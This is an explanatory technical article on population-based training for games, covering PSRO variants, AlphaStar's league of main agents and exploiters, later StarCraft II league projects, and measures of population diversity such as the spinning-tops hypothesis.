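The result is weaker for games like poker, where players remember what they have seen and each position has only one history leading to it. Zhang and Sandholm also construct a two-player zero-sum game of this kind in which double oracle takes exponentially many rounds, but only if it starts from the worst possible strategies and breaks every tie in the way that delays it most. The construction fails if the algorithm adds only responses that improve its score by some minimum amount. It is not known whether double oracle can be exponentially slow in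 such games with ordinary tie-breaking. Zhang and Sandholm note that in practice it tends to reach strong play within tens or hundreds of rounds, even in games too large to enumerate.

Changing the solver doesn't remove the problem. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any solver that uses only the table, and for any number $N$, there is a symmetric game with $N$ strategies in which PSRO either never reaches equilibrium or reaches it only after adding all $N$. This covers equilibrium, uniform and replicator solvers. The table holds no information about strategies outside it, so for any such solver, some game has unseen strategies that make the solver's choices unhelpful. In some of these games, PSRO would finish in a few rounds if its solver had access to the full game, but nobody has that access in games where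 training is worthwhile.

### Mixing actions instead of whole policies

PSRO is inefficient partly because it treats each policy as a single move. Suppose two poker policies differ in ten situations, and in each one the first policy bets while the second checks. PSRO can play the first policy 30% of the time and the second 70%, but it cannot take the first policy's action in one situation and the second policy's action in another. To get that combination, it has to train a third policy.

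Extensive-form double oracle (XDO) removes this restriction. Its small game is a tree instead of a table, and in each situation the tree includes every action that any policy in the population would take. The two policies that differ in ten situations therefore supply $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations. XDO solves this tree with counterfactual regret minimisation, an algorithm that repeatedly raises the probability of actions that would have done better in each situation. XDO then expands the tree with the actions of a new best response.

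For games in tree form, XDO is guaranteed to finish in a number of rounds that grows only polynomially with the size of the game, as Zhang and Sandholm note. This guarantee is most useful for games of moderate size, because no-limit hold'em is so large that even a polynomial bound is enormous. Every new action in a round also creates many new combinations, and Bighashdel and colleagues note in their survey that evaluating them takes more simulation than a round of double oracle.

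In Lanctot and colleagues' poker experiments, PSRO reduced exploitability faster than neural fictitious self-play at first, but then levelled off while neural fictitious self-play reached a lower figure. This may be because PSRO mixes policies rather than actions. Lanctot and colleagues attributed the result to the average-policy network in neural fictitious self-play, which can learn accurate probabilities for situations deep in the game, whereas PSRO chooses among complete policies before the first card. PSRO won more from fixed opponents, however, presumably because its policies were trained specifically to exploit other players.

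### Pipeline, Anytime and Self-Play PSRO

In standard PSRO, each policy must finish training before the next can start. Lanctot and colleagues had already tried training a fixed number of levels at the same time in the parallel version from the laser-tag test, with each level learning against the levels below it while those were still changing. Pipeline PSRO organises this more carefully by giving every policy in training a level and training them all in parallel, each against the equilibrium of the policies below it. By the time the lower policies are finished, a higher one is already partly trained. This saves waiting time but not computation, since the program still trains a separate policy for every addition. The survey reports that Pipeline PSRO achieved state-of-the-art results in Barrage Stratego, a short version of the board game in which players cannot see the identity of each other's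 pieces.

Adding a policy can also make the result worse, and Anytime PSRO addresses this weakness. Suppose a cautious strategy, C, loses at most 0.1 per game to any opponent. The best response to C is D, which beats C by 0.1 per game but loses every game to a third strategy, E. E only draws with C. A population of C alone has an exploitability of 0.1. After PSRO adds D, the equilibrium of the table is to always play D, and the exploitability rises to 1, so stopping the run then gives a worse result than stopping a round earlier.

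Anytime PSRO looks for the mixture of the population's policies that is hardest for any opponent in the full game to exploit, instead of the table's equilibrium. In the example, that mixture plays C ten times out of eleven and D once, and it loses at most 0.09. Since a larger population includes all the mixtures of a smaller one, the best mixture can never become more exploitable as the population grows. The program finds this mixture by training an opponent to beat the current mixture while shifting the mixture towards the policies that do better against that opponent.

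The same idea gives a better mixture when W is in the game but not in the population. The even mixture of rock, paper and scissors loses 0.5 per game to W. The least exploitable mixture plays rock 13% of the time, paper 33% and scissors 53%, and loses at most 0.2 per game. Training can find this mixture only if the opponent discovers W, so Anytime PSRO depends on its oracle as much as the original does.

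The survey mentions an objection to the usual argument for Anytime PSRO. As a population grows, its least exploitable mixture never becomes more exploitable, whichever solver was used to choose the new policies. This is a reason to play that mixture at the end, but it does not show that training against it finds better policies.

Self-Play PSRO adds two policies per round instead of one. One is a best response to the least exploitable mixture, as in Anytime PSRO, and the other is a response to the opponent's newest policy. According to Zhang and Sandholm, the aim is to add randomised policies to the population in the hope of learning faster. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a single policy that randomises evenly can replace three that each always play a different move. The survey reports that adding the second policy improved on Anytime PSRO.

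### Choosing additions by their effect on the population

The methods so far choose a mixture to train against and accept whatever best response the training produces. Global PSRO, by Zhang and colleagues, trains several candidates and keeps the one that most reduces population exploitability, which is the exploitability of the least exploitable mixture of the population's strategies. In the game with W, a population of rock, paper and scissors has a population exploitability of 0.2.

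In each round, the program first collects a set of mixtures, one from an ordinary solver and the rest at random, and trains a best response to each. A single network, which takes the mixture as an additional input, produces all the responses, so the program does not have to train each from scratch. The program then estimates the population exploitability that would result from adding each response separately, using the same kind of contest between a mixture and an opponent as Anytime PSRO. It keeps the response with the lowest estimate, along with the opponent that trained against the population containing that response.

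Zhang and colleagues tested the method in Kuhn poker, Leduc hold'em, Liar's Dice and Goofspiel, a game in which players bid cards from their hands to win prize cards. All methods had the same total number of interactions with the game, including those that Global PSRO spends on evaluating candidates. The largest test was Goofspiel with 13 cards, where the final figures after 153.6 million steps were:

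| Method | Estimated population exploitability |
|---|---|
| Global PSRO | 0.046 |
| NeuPL, which stores the population in one network (best of four solvers) | 0.132 |
| PSRO with a bonus for variety (best of four solvers) | 0.149 |
| PSRO with the AlphaRank solver, which ranks policies by simulated evolution | 0.178 |
| Anytime PSRO | 0.191 |
| PSRO with the equilibrium solver | 0.193 |
| PSRO with a minimum share for every policy | 0.366 |

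Global PSRO's advantage is large compared with the variation between its four runs, which had a reported spread of 0.016 at the end. The solver with a minimum share did worst on this measure, although Lanctot and colleagues had designed it to produce more general policies. In the smallest game, Kuhn poker, the ordinary equilibrium solver was competitive and sometimes slightly better, because a few policies represent most of that game.

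In the smaller games, choosing the candidate at random or training only one removed most of the benefit, which suggests that the improvement comes from the selection and not just the shared network. But the figures for 13-card Goofspiel are estimates from a trained opponent, so the true exploitability may be higher. The figures also describe the best mixture the population allows, which a user still has to find before playing.

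The method's speed guarantees apply to the slow games that Zhang and colleagues constructed. If the equilibrium of such a game consists of one strategy, and the program tries enough random mixtures, it needs to add at most about four strategies on average. The method would not help in Zhang and Sandholm's number game, because it can only choose among best responses to mixtures of strategies already in the population. If the highest number found is 5, the best response to any mixture of the numbers up to 5 is at most 6, so each addition raises the highest number by at most one.

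### Making best responses cheaper

Training best responses takes most of the computation in PSRO, and standard PSRO trains a separate one for each player in every round. In *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*, Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026) collect one set of games in which all players follow the current mixture, and use it to train every player's response. This halves the number of training games with two players and reduces it further with more.

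The difficulty is that a best response often does something that the current mixture never does, and the recorded games say nothing about what would happen then. In Kuhn poker this hardly mattered because the games covered every situation. In Leduc hold'em, exploitability stopped falling at a higher level than with standard PSRO. Bighashdel and colleagues tried three remedies:

- The learner may depart from the current mixture only in situations that appear often enough in the recorded games. This was safe but too cautious to get close to standard PSRO.
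- Each player makes some random moves while the games are being recorded. This helped moderately when 10% of moves were random, and more than 40% made the results worse than with no exploration.
- Each player sometimes follows the best response that it is currently learning. This came close to standard PSRO in Leduc hold'em with half as many training games, about one million instead of two million over 100 rounds.

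A hybrid that trained separate responses in every tenth round closed most of the remaining gap while using about 10% more games. In three simulated environments with moving agents, the version that follows the current best response also did about as well as standard PSRO. The researchers estimated exploitability there by training three opponents from different starting points and using the most successful one.

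Bighashdel and colleagues prove that the final mixture is within $\varepsilon + 2R\delta$ of an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. Here $\varepsilon$ is the error of the best responses, $R$ is the difference between the highest and lowest payoff, and $\delta$ is the share of exploratory moves. The best results came with $\delta = 0.5$, which makes the bound $\varepsilon + R$. No player can gain more than $R$ by changing strategy, so this bound guarantees nothing. The evidence for the method therefore comes from its experiments, which used small poker games and simple simulated environments.

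### Oracles that write programs

The methods described so far find the next policy with reinforcement learning or, in small games, an exact calculation. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) keeps PSRO's response oracle but uses a language model to write each policy as a program, so the population consists of programs. A person can read a program and see, for example, that it always folds a certain hand, which they can't see directly from a neural network's weights.

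The change also affects which strategies a run can reach. A program can contain a whole plan from the start, so a strategy like using air units in StarCraft does not have to emerge through small improvements. A language model has also learned from people's written descriptions of how they play games, so it may propose human strategies that a network starting from random moves would miss. But a program may be a poor way to express the fine judgement that a network learns from millions of positions, and a model may keep proposing familiar ideas. If the oracle's proposals don't include W, the table of results will still look solved, whether its policies are networks or programs.

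## How do exploiter agents and leagues work?

PSRO freezes each new policy after training, so only policies trained in later rounds can address its weaknesses. In a league, exploiters look for weaknesses in the main agent, the one developers will eventually use, while it is still training and can learn from what they find.

The standard design is the league behind AlphaStar, which plays StarCraft II, a video game in which two players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings in real time. DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), reports that even fictitious self-play had not produced strong agents in this game. It compares an exploiter to a friend who helps a player practise. The friend only has to play the strategy that exposes the player's flaw, not beat everyone.

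### AlphaStar's three types of agent

AlphaStar's league trained 12 agents at once for 44 days. Each of the game's three playable races (Protoss, Terran and Zerg, which have different units and buildings) had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters. At intervals the program saved a frozen copy of an agent, called a player, and added it to the pool of possible opponents. By the end the pool held almost 900 players. Vinyals and colleagues give these rules for the three types:

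| Agent | Opponents | When the program saves a copy | Return to the starting network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 35% current main agents, 50% all past players, 15% past main agents that it can no longer beat and past main exploiters | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
| Main exploiter | Current main agents, plus their older copies while it is still losing badly | When it beats all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After every copy |
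| League exploiter | All past players | When it beats every player in the league in more than 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | After a copy, with 25% probability |

A step is one decision by the agent. Each agent trained on about 50,000 steps per second, so 2 billion steps took about 11 hours, and each main agent produced about 95 copies over the 44 days. If a main agent has no forgotten opponents or strong exploiters to face, the 15% share goes to self-play.

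A main exploiter begins each attempt from a network that imitates human players. This network was rated above 84% of ranked players, but a main agent that has trained for weeks is much stronger, and an exploiter that loses every game learns very little. So while the exploiter wins fewer than 20% of its games against the current main agent, it spends half its time playing older copies of the main agents, mostly those close to its own level. Once it passes 20%, it plays mostly against the current ones. When it reaches the 70% mark or runs out of time, a copy of it joins the pool, the main agents start training against that copy, and the exploiter starts again from the imitation network.

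The resets keep the exploiters varied. An exploiter that kept training from its last success would probably find variations on the same weakness, so starting over gives it a chance to find a different one. Main agents never reset, because they have to build up answers to everything the exploiters have found.

League exploiters look for a strategy that no player in the pool can beat. Main exploiters don't target league exploiters, so such a strategy can survive even if a prepared opponent would beat it easily. This is useful because human players also use strategies that work only against an unprepared opponent.

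### Prioritised fictitious self-play

The main agents' games against past players follow a rule called prioritised fictitious self-play. Late in training, equal probabilities would waste many games on players that the agent beats almost every time, so the prioritised version makes the probability depend on the agent's win rate. If $x_B$ is the share of games that agent $A$ wins against opponent $B$, the probability of drawing $B$ is

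$$P(B) = \frac{f(x_B)}{\sum_{C} f(x_C)},$$

where the sum runs over all candidate opponents. Vinyals and colleagues use two weighting functions:

$$f_{\text{hard}}(x) = (1-x)^p \qquad\text{and}\qquad f_{\text{var}}(x) = x(1-x).$$

The first weighting favours the opponents that beat the agent most often, and a larger exponent $p$ gives them a larger share of the games. The second favours opponents at about the agent's own level. Main agents normally use the first but switch to the second when they are struggling. Main exploiters use the second while they are still losing.

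Suppose an agent has three past opponents and beats them in 95%, 60% and 20% of games. With $p = 2$, the first function gives them weights of $0.05^2 = 0.0025$, $0.4^2 = 0.16$ and $0.8^2 = 0.64$. Dividing each by their sum, 0.8025, gives the shares in the fourth column:

| Agent's win rate | Equal weights | $1-x$ | $(1-x)^2$ | $x(1-x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 33% | 4% | 0.3% | 11% |
| 60% | 33% | 32% | 20% | 54% |
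| 20% | 33% | 64% | 80% | 36% |

With $(1-x)^2$, the agent plays four out of five games against the opponent that usually beats it and almost none against the one it has mastered. An opponent it always beats gets a weight of zero. The program keeps re-estimating the win rates, so the weight rises again if the agent forgets how to beat that opponent and its estimated win rate falls.

### Why equal weights would lose a rare exploit

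An exploiter's copy is one player among hundreds, so if all players are weighted equally, the main agent could ignore it and still have a high average win rate. Suppose the pool holds 99 ordinary players, each of which the main agent beats in 90% of games, and one exploiter that always beats the main agent. The agent could learn a defence that wins 60% of games against the exploiter, but the defence uses some early resources, which lowers the win rate against each of the other players by one percentage point. Learning it would lower the agent's average win rate from 89.1% to 88.7%.

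With equal weights, the agent's average win rate is 89.1% without the defence and 88.7% with it. Training rewards the average, so it pushes the agent to drop the defence and keep losing to the exploiter. With $(1-x)^2$, the exploiter gets just over half of the games, and the defence raises the average win rate across all games from 45% to 74%. Once the agent has learned the defence, the exploiter's share falls to about 12%. This is still enough to preserve the defence, which raises the average as long as the share stays above 1.6%.

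Vinyals and colleagues describe the first weighting function as a smooth approximation to maximising the worst result instead of the average one. But the convergence theorem for fictitious play doesn't cover it, and prioritising does not prevent cycles by itself. If an agent always plays rock against frozen copies of rock, paper and scissors, and a draw counts as half a win, $(1-x)^2$ gives paper 80% of the games and rock 20%. The best single move against this mixture is scissors. Once the agent switches to scissors, the weights change and the best move becomes paper, and after the next switch it is rock again. The method works better in StarCraft because a player can see part of what the opponent is doing, which is also why past versions help in Dota.

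Mixing in self-play also matters. In a smaller experiment with main agents only, Vinyals and colleagues compared four ways of choosing opponents. The last column, the proxy for forgetting, is the lowest win rate against any past version, averaged over training:

| Opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| Half self-play, half prioritised | 1,540 | 71% |
| Self-play only | 1,519 | 46% |
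| Prioritised only | 1,273 | about 70% |
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | about 70% |

Playing only past versions prevented much of self-play's forgetting but produced weaker agents. The half-and-half mixture matched the better result in both columns.

### What the exploiters added

Vinyals and colleagues then added the exploiters to main agents that used the half-and-half mixture. They ran these experiments on one map, Protoss against Protoss, for up to 10 billion steps, while each main agent in the full run took about 190 billion.

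| League | Elo of the main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

Relative population performance, a measure from Balduzzi and colleagues, compares two whole leagues. Each side chooses the best mixture of its own players, knowing that the other side does the same. The score is the share of games the first side wins, counting draws as half a win. In rock-paper-scissors, a league with only rock and paper scores 33% against a league with all three moves. Adding players raises the score only if they bring useful variety, so a hundred more copies of paper would leave it at 33%, but adding scissors would raise it to 50%.

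The Elo column is more useful in practice because it shows that the main agents became stronger, not just the league around them. But the 57 test opponents included 20 early league exploiters from the full AlphaStar run, so agents that had trained with league exploiters may have had an advantage from practising against similar opponents. Neither column measures losses to strategies that are missing from all the leagues and test agents.

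Vinyals and colleagues also prepared 17 validation agents that the league never trained against. They trained these agents without exploiters and made each follow one hand-picked strategy, such as early flying units or a cannon rush, in which a Protoss player builds defensive towers next to the opponent's base. Over the 44 days, the number of validation agents that the main agents beat in more than 80 of 160 games increased. This is better evidence of coverage than results within the league because the opponents were new, although their strategies were less so, since the researchers took them from the same kind of human data that shaped the main agents' openings.

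The results between the frozen players show how different the exploiters were from the main agents. Among the Protoss players, Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3,000,000 rock-paper-scissors cycles that included at least one exploiter, and only about 200 among main agents alone. They counted a cycle only if each player beat the next in at least 70% of games.

Groups of three players that included an exploiter had 15,000 times as many cycles as groups made up only of main agents. Part of this gap exists because main agents were only about a third of the Protoss pool, so about 30 times as many groups included an exploiter as did not. Cycles were still several hundred times more common per group when an exploiter was included. Newer main agents consistently beat older ones, while exploiters used narrow strategies that beat some opponents and lost to others.

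The main exploiters also became less successful as training went on. Vinyals and colleagues took this as a sign that the main agents were becoming robust, but the exploiters may instead have fallen too far behind to find the remaining weaknesses. They always started from the same imitation network and had about a day to catch up with an agent that kept improving. Two later StarCraft II projects found evidence for this second explanation.

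### What happened at a smaller scale

*TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) rebuilt AlphaStar's league at Tencent with much less computation, and trained on game data at about a thirtieth of AlphaStar's speed. It used one race, Zerg, and one map. The league had one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters. The main agent improved steadily, but in several training runs it settled within a few days on one of two early attacks, and the whole league used only a few types of unit.

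Han and colleagues give several reasons. At their speed, each exploiter attempt would have taken more than ten days with as many steps as AlphaStar used, so the pool would have gained very few players. With shorter attempts, the exploiters could hardly catch up with the main agent, and the gap widened over time. The imitation network was also weaker than AlphaStar's, and games between two Zerg players offer fewer chances for new strategies than games between three races. The plain recipe therefore depends on exploiters becoming competitive quickly after each reset.

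The team's solution was to give exploiters better starting points. It trained six versions of the imitation network, each on human games that featured a particular unit or strategy, and added three new kinds of exploiter:

- A specific exploiter starts from one of the six specialised networks, so it begins with a strategy that the general network would rarely try.
- An evolutionary exploiter starts from whichever of its earlier copies does best against the current main agent. It can become very strong, but it may add several nearly identical opponents in a row, which disrupted the main agent's training in trials.
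- An adaptive evolutionary exploiter continues from an earlier copy that wins between 20% and 50% of games against the main agent, choosing the one closest to 50%. If no unused copy qualifies, it returns to its starting network.

The adaptive version tends to keep several lines of attack available. For example, if one unused copy wins 48% of games and another wins 40%, the exploiter continues from the first and keeps the second in case it becomes the closest match later. The final league combined the adaptive rule with the other types, using eight exploiters and one main agent.

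In week-long comparisons with the plain league, the more varied league as a whole scored only slightly better on relative population performance, but its main agents scored clearly better. Each new exploiter had half as many graphics processors as an exploiter in the plain league, so it was probably weaker individually. The main agents apparently gained more from playing against many strategies than from playing against a few strong ones.

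The researchers also rewarded the main agent for following a few hand-written rules, such as building a structure that counters flying units after seeing that the opponent has them. Late in the 57-day run, they discouraged each agent from moving far from its own copy of about 12 hours earlier, at least in the first four minutes of a game. This second change produced a large improvement in the comparisons, so the exploiters account for only part of the final agent's strength.

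Han and colleagues tested the main agent against exploiters that represented strategies in the league. It built different units against different opponents, such as many ground units that can shoot upwards to fight a flying army. This shows that one network can store several counter-strategies and choose between them, but not that it can counter a strategy it never trained against.

### Telling exploiters where to look

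The second project used more computation than Han and colleagues, though less than AlphaStar, and improved the exploiters differently. In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023) reimplemented AlphaStar's league and found that its exploiters gradually stopped beating the main agent. They suggest that an exploiter searching freely is unlikely to find the few strategies that still work against a strong opponent, so their system, ROA-Star, assigns most exploiters a particular strategy.

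Huang and colleagues collected 193 strategies by grouping openings from human games. Each strategy lists the first 20 units and buildings in order, along with totals for the whole game. While the main agent practises them, the program records how often the agent wins with each strategy and how far it departs from the prescribed order. These two records determine what the exploiters try:

| Type of exploiter | Share of resets | Starting network | Assigned strategy |
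|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitative | 30% | The current main agent | One of the 10% with which the main agent wins most |
| Explorative | 50% | The imitation network | One of the 15% that the main agent follows least accurately |
| Unconditioned, as in AlphaStar | 20% | The imitation network | None |

An exploitative exploiter has all the main agent's skill and works on one strong strategy for its whole attempt, so it tends to find weaknesses in how the main agent fights. An explorative exploiter works on plans that the main agent has little experience with, so it is more likely to find gaps in the main agent's strategy.

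Explorative exploiters need a different reward from AlphaStar's, which measures how similar the agent's build order is to the target. An agent can earn much of that reward by building the common units in the list and leaving out the unusual building that makes the strategy work. ROA-Star rewards only the items that the agent builds correctly before its first mistake, and adds a training signal that pushes the agent towards the item it got wrong.

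Huang and colleagues tested this on six rarely used build orders, measuring how often an exploiter built the last item correctly after completing everything before it. The rate was 0% for all six with AlphaStar's reward after 400 million steps, and between 50% and 80% with the new reward. The way the old reward was written therefore kept exploiters from reaching whole strategies found in the human data.

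A main agent also has to recognise a strategy before it can use the right defence. In StarCraft, each player sees only the areas near their own units and buildings, and Huang and colleagues observed that AlphaStar rarely scouted well. They trained a separate network on human games to infer the opponent's hidden units, research and buildings from what the player can see, and passed its summary to the agents. Agents also received a reward every 30 seconds if their predictions about the opponent had improved, which encouraged them to scout.

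Main agents with and without opponent modelling played against opponents trained to always follow one of four strategies. Opponent modelling raised the main agent's win rate from 22% to 52% against one early attack, and by 6 to 10 percentage points against the other three strategies. League training against a surprise attack will therefore have limited benefit if the main agent cannot tell that the attack is coming.

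The goal-conditioned exploiters and the opponent modelling worked best together. After five days of training, the researchers played the main agents from different versions of the method against each other and recorded each agent's worst result. It was 50% for ROA-Star and 6% for the reimplemented AlphaStar, while versions with only some of the changes scored between 12% and 21%. In a second comparison, they trained the two full leagues for ten days and tested each main agent against every player in both:

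| Measure | Reimplemented AlphaStar | ROA-Star |
|---|---|---|
| Worst win rate | 1% | 44% |
| Average win rate | 70.2% | 84.1% |
| Relative population performance | 0.22 | 0.78 |

The average win rates differ by 14 percentage points, while the worst win rates differ by 43. The plain league produced an agent that usually won but lost almost every game to at least one opponent. This comparison used one race, one map and ROA-Star's smaller computing budget, so it doesn't show how well the original AlphaStar, which trained for 44 days, would do. But Huang and colleagues note that Grandmaster players also beat the original AlphaStar with cannon rushes, even though a cannon rush was one of the example validation strategies.

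### Using the main agent's own judgement as a reward

Exploiters can also learn faster if they know which of their moves are working. An exploiter usually receives a reward only at the end of a game, but its opponent is a frozen network that the developers can inspect. Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax Exploiter*, use the main agent's estimate of its own prospects as an extra reward. After the exploiter's action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$, the reward is

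$$R_{\text{minimax}}(s_t, a_t) = R(s_t, a_t) - \alpha\,\gamma \max_a Q(s_{t+1}, a).$$

Here $R$ is the ordinary game reward, and $Q(s_{t+1}, a)$ is the result the main agent expects from choosing action $a$ in the next situation. The factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, discounts later rewards, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the extra signal, which is zero if the game ends on that move.

Suppose a win is worth +1, a loss is worth −1, and $\alpha = 0.1$. If the main agent's expected result is 0.8, the exploiter would receive about −0.08 for the move. If a better move lowers the main agent's expected result to −0.5, the exploiter would receive about +0.05 immediately, without waiting for the game to end. A further adjustment then keeps the extra reward at or below zero, so that an exploiter cannot collect points by prolonging a game it is winning.

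Bairamian and colleagues tested the method in For Honor, a commercial sword-fighting game, using a league of one main agent and one main exploiter. An exploiter counted as finished once it won 85% of its duels against the frozen main agent. In 100 hours, the league with the new reward produced 16 finished exploiters, and the league with the ordinary reward produced 13. The new-reward league's main agent won 80% of 1,000 duels against the ordinary league's main agent. It also won 70% and 66% against the main agents from two leagues whose exploiters had hand-designed rewards for avoiding or landing hits. Each main agent came from its league's best run, so the figures don't show how reliable the advantage is.

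In Atari Boxing, a simple reward for every punch landed worked better than the extra reward, because getting hit in that game carries little penalty. The method depends on how accurately the main agent judges its position. In Connect 4, an exploiter that relied entirely on a deliberately imperfect judgement failed to learn, while one that mixed in a small amount of it learned faster than the baseline.

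This dependence could limit which weaknesses the exploiter finds. The extra reward is highest where the main agent estimates that it is losing. If the main agent wrongly estimates that it is winning, the extra reward discourages the exploiter from continuing, even though such a mistake may be the most valuable to find. The small values of $\alpha$ reduce this effect, and the exploiter can still receive the ordinary reward for winning. Bairamian and colleagues acknowledge that the added reward may change which policy is best for the exploiter. They apply it only to the exploiters, so the main agent still trains on the actual result of the game.

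### Recent leagues often leave out the exploiters

Zhang and colleagues note in their survey that dividing agents into three types significantly increases training computation. Several projects from 2026 keep the pool of past opponents but leave out the dedicated exploiters.

*Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a team of drones that learn to catch a moving target while the target learns to escape. Each side plays half its training episodes against the other side's latest version and half against past versions chosen by priority. The pursuers more often face past targets that make them crash or that avoid capture for a long time.

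In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the learner races against its own past versions 75% of the time. Otherwise, its opponents come from a fixed pool of 20 policies. Four of these learned only to drive fast laps and are aggressive because they ignore opponents. The other 16 come from a separate run in which four agents learned together. The pool adds behaviour that the learner's past versions lack, but its policies don't adapt to the learner's current weaknesses.

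The poker agent in *AlphaExploitem* (2026) trains against a league of fixed size, ranked by Elo. If the current agent's rating is higher than the weakest member's, it replaces that member. This keeps the league strong, but it could discard a specialist strategy that beats the current agent and loses to most others. The agent also trains against deliberately flawed opponents and a separate store of old versions, because it is meant to learn to exploit mistakes.

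*Learning to Contest* (2026) compares two ways of training cooperating agents to stop a selfish one from taking more than its share of a resource. One version trained against a fixed opponent that always claims the resource, and the other against a growing pool of learned exploiters. A selfish agent was then trained as a best response to each version. On a scale where 6 means a group of six agents is completely unprotected, the selfish agent scored between 1.90 and 2.24 against the first version and between 1.20 and 1.51 against the second. In this small setting, agents learned better defences from opponents that adapted than from one that always did the same thing.

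*FightLadder* (2024), a benchmark based on fighting games such as Street Fighter, uses a smaller version of AlphaStar's full design. Each side has one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters, and the paper compares this league with fictitious self-play and PSRO. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, reports that league training and PSRO made the agents more robust, but a newly trained exploiter could still beat the agents from every method.

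## What does a varied population add, and how much variety is needed?

The exploiters in AlphaStar's league and in Han and colleagues' smaller one seemed to help partly by adding variety. Researchers have therefore tried to define variety, reward it directly, and work out how much of it a game requires.

### Two meanings of population-based training

The phrase "population-based training" has two meanings. One is a method for tuning networks that Max Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2017. A program trains several networks in parallel, each with its own settings, such as the learning rate (how strongly each batch of experience changes the network). Periodically, it replaces weaker networks with copies of stronger ones and slightly changes the copies' settings. Good settings spread this way, and settings can keep changing during training. The method also works for networks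 that don't play games.

The other meaning is training against a set of different opponents, as in fictitious play, PSRO and leagues.

DeepMind's 2019 capture-the-flag agents combined the two. They played a mode of the shooter game Quake III Arena in which each team tries to carry the other team's flag back to its own base. According to Vinyals and colleagues, several agents trained by competing with one another while evolution adjusted their pseudo-rewards, which are extra rewards on top of the match result. The match result alone gives little information about which of thousands of actions mattered. A small reward for picking up the flag gives earlier feedback, but nobody knows in advance how large it should be, so evolution sets its size by copying the agents whose rewards lead to wins.

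The two uses of a population can work against each other. Copying a strong agent over a weak one leaves two members that play almost identically, so the other agents have fewer kinds of opponent to practise against. The copying may also delete a specialist that loses to most of the population but beats the best agent, which is the kind of opponent an exploiter is meant to supply.

### Describing a population by its results

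Balduzzi and colleagues describe a population by the results that mixtures of its agents can produce. Each agent has a row in a table showing its average payoff against every member of the population. A mixture's results are a weighted average of these rows, and all such averages together form a geometric shape called the empirical gamescape. The gamescape is a line segment for rock and paper, and a triangle for rock, paper and scissors. Adding a second copy of scissors leaves the triangle unchanged, as does adding any agent that behaves like a mixture of the others.

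The gamescape's number of dimensions shows how cyclic the population is. If agents differ only in skill, the gamescape is a line, however many agents there are. A cycle of five agents, in which each beats the next and draws with the rest, has a four-dimensional gamescape.

Balduzzi and colleagues also define a score called effective diversity. If $A_{ij}$ is what agent $i$ earns against agent $j$, and $p_i$ is agent $i$'s share in the equilibrium of the table, then

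$$d = \sum_{i,j} p_i\, p_j \max(A_{ij}, 0).$$

Only agents with a share in the equilibrium contribute to the score, so adding agents that lose in new ways doesn't raise it. In rock-paper-scissors, each of the three winning pairings contributes $\tfrac13 \times \tfrac13 \times 1$, for a total of 1/3. If one agent beats all the others, the equilibrium consists of that agent alone and the score is zero.

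The score also depends on how decisive the wins are. If each move beat the next by only 0.2 points per game on average, the score would be 0.067. Two players who mix their moves evenly tie on average in both the decisive and indecisive versions of rock-paper-scissors, but a player can win more from an opponent who always plays rock in the decisive version. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore want training to continue after the population contains an equilibrium, so that the population also learns to exploit weaker play.

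### Spinning tops and the number of opponents

The number of opponents a learner needs depends on how many styles of play are competitive at a given level of skill. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* hypothesizes that this number is small among the strongest strategies, largest at middling skill, and small again among the weakest. A plot of such a game, with strength as height and the number of strategies that form cycles as width, looks like a spinning top.

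The argument starts from the premise that people enjoy games that reward practice and offer several styles that counter one another. Rewarding practice requires a strong transitive part. As players improve, skill matters more relative to style. There is little variety at the lowest skill level because few strategies lose to everything.

The simplest version of the theory sorts strategies into layers. Every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, so cycles occur only within a layer. Suppose the widest layer holds five strategies arranged in a circle, where each beats the next two and loses to the other two. A learner that only has to beat its latest opponent can go round this circle forever, and so can one that has to beat its latest two. A learner that must beat all five at once can't, because no strategy beats itself. Any strategy that does beat all five comes from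 a higher layer.

The paper proves a general version of this. If a learner always finds a strategy that beats its whole population, it keeps moving up through the layers as long as the population is at least as large as the widest layer it has not yet passed. That size is sufficient but not always necessary, since three opponents would be enough in the example. Once the learner is past the widest layer, it needs fewer opponents at each step.

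Real games do not divide so cleanly, so the paper also defines a looser grouping called Nash clustering. The top cluster contains every strategy used in the equilibrium of the whole table. Removing those strategies and solving the remaining table gives the next cluster, and so on. A population that contains a complete cluster has a similar guarantee, because any policy that beats all its members belongs to a higher cluster.

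However, a higher cluster is better only as a whole, and its individual members can lose to strategies in lower clusters. In the game with the fourth strategy W, which beats rock and paper and loses half a point to scissors, the top cluster is rock, scissors and W, and the second is paper alone. Paper still beats rock every time.

#### The evidence for the shape

To test the hypothesis, the researchers needed strategies at every skill level. They ran two standard game-playing search algorithms with different amounts of search, using many random seeds for each setting, and added agents that tried to lose. This produced about 1,000 agents per game. They examined nine real games, including Connect Four, tic-tac-toe and StarCraft II. For StarCraft II, they used agents from AlphaStar's training instead.

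All nine showed the spinning-top shape. In Go on a 3×3 board, for example, the clusters were largest in the middle of the skill range and shrank towards both ends, though even the strongest play needed some variety. Blotto, a game theorists use to study how to divide limited resources, did not have this shape. Its clusters kept growing towards the top of the skill range because stronger play requires mixing more allocations.

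The researchers then simulated learning within each sample. They started with a population of the weakest agents and repeatedly replaced the oldest member with the weakest agent that beat the population on average. Small populations went round in cycles, but those above a critical size reached the strongest agents in almost all the experiments. No population size was enough in an artificial game that was purely cyclic, while a single opponent was enough in a purely transitive one.

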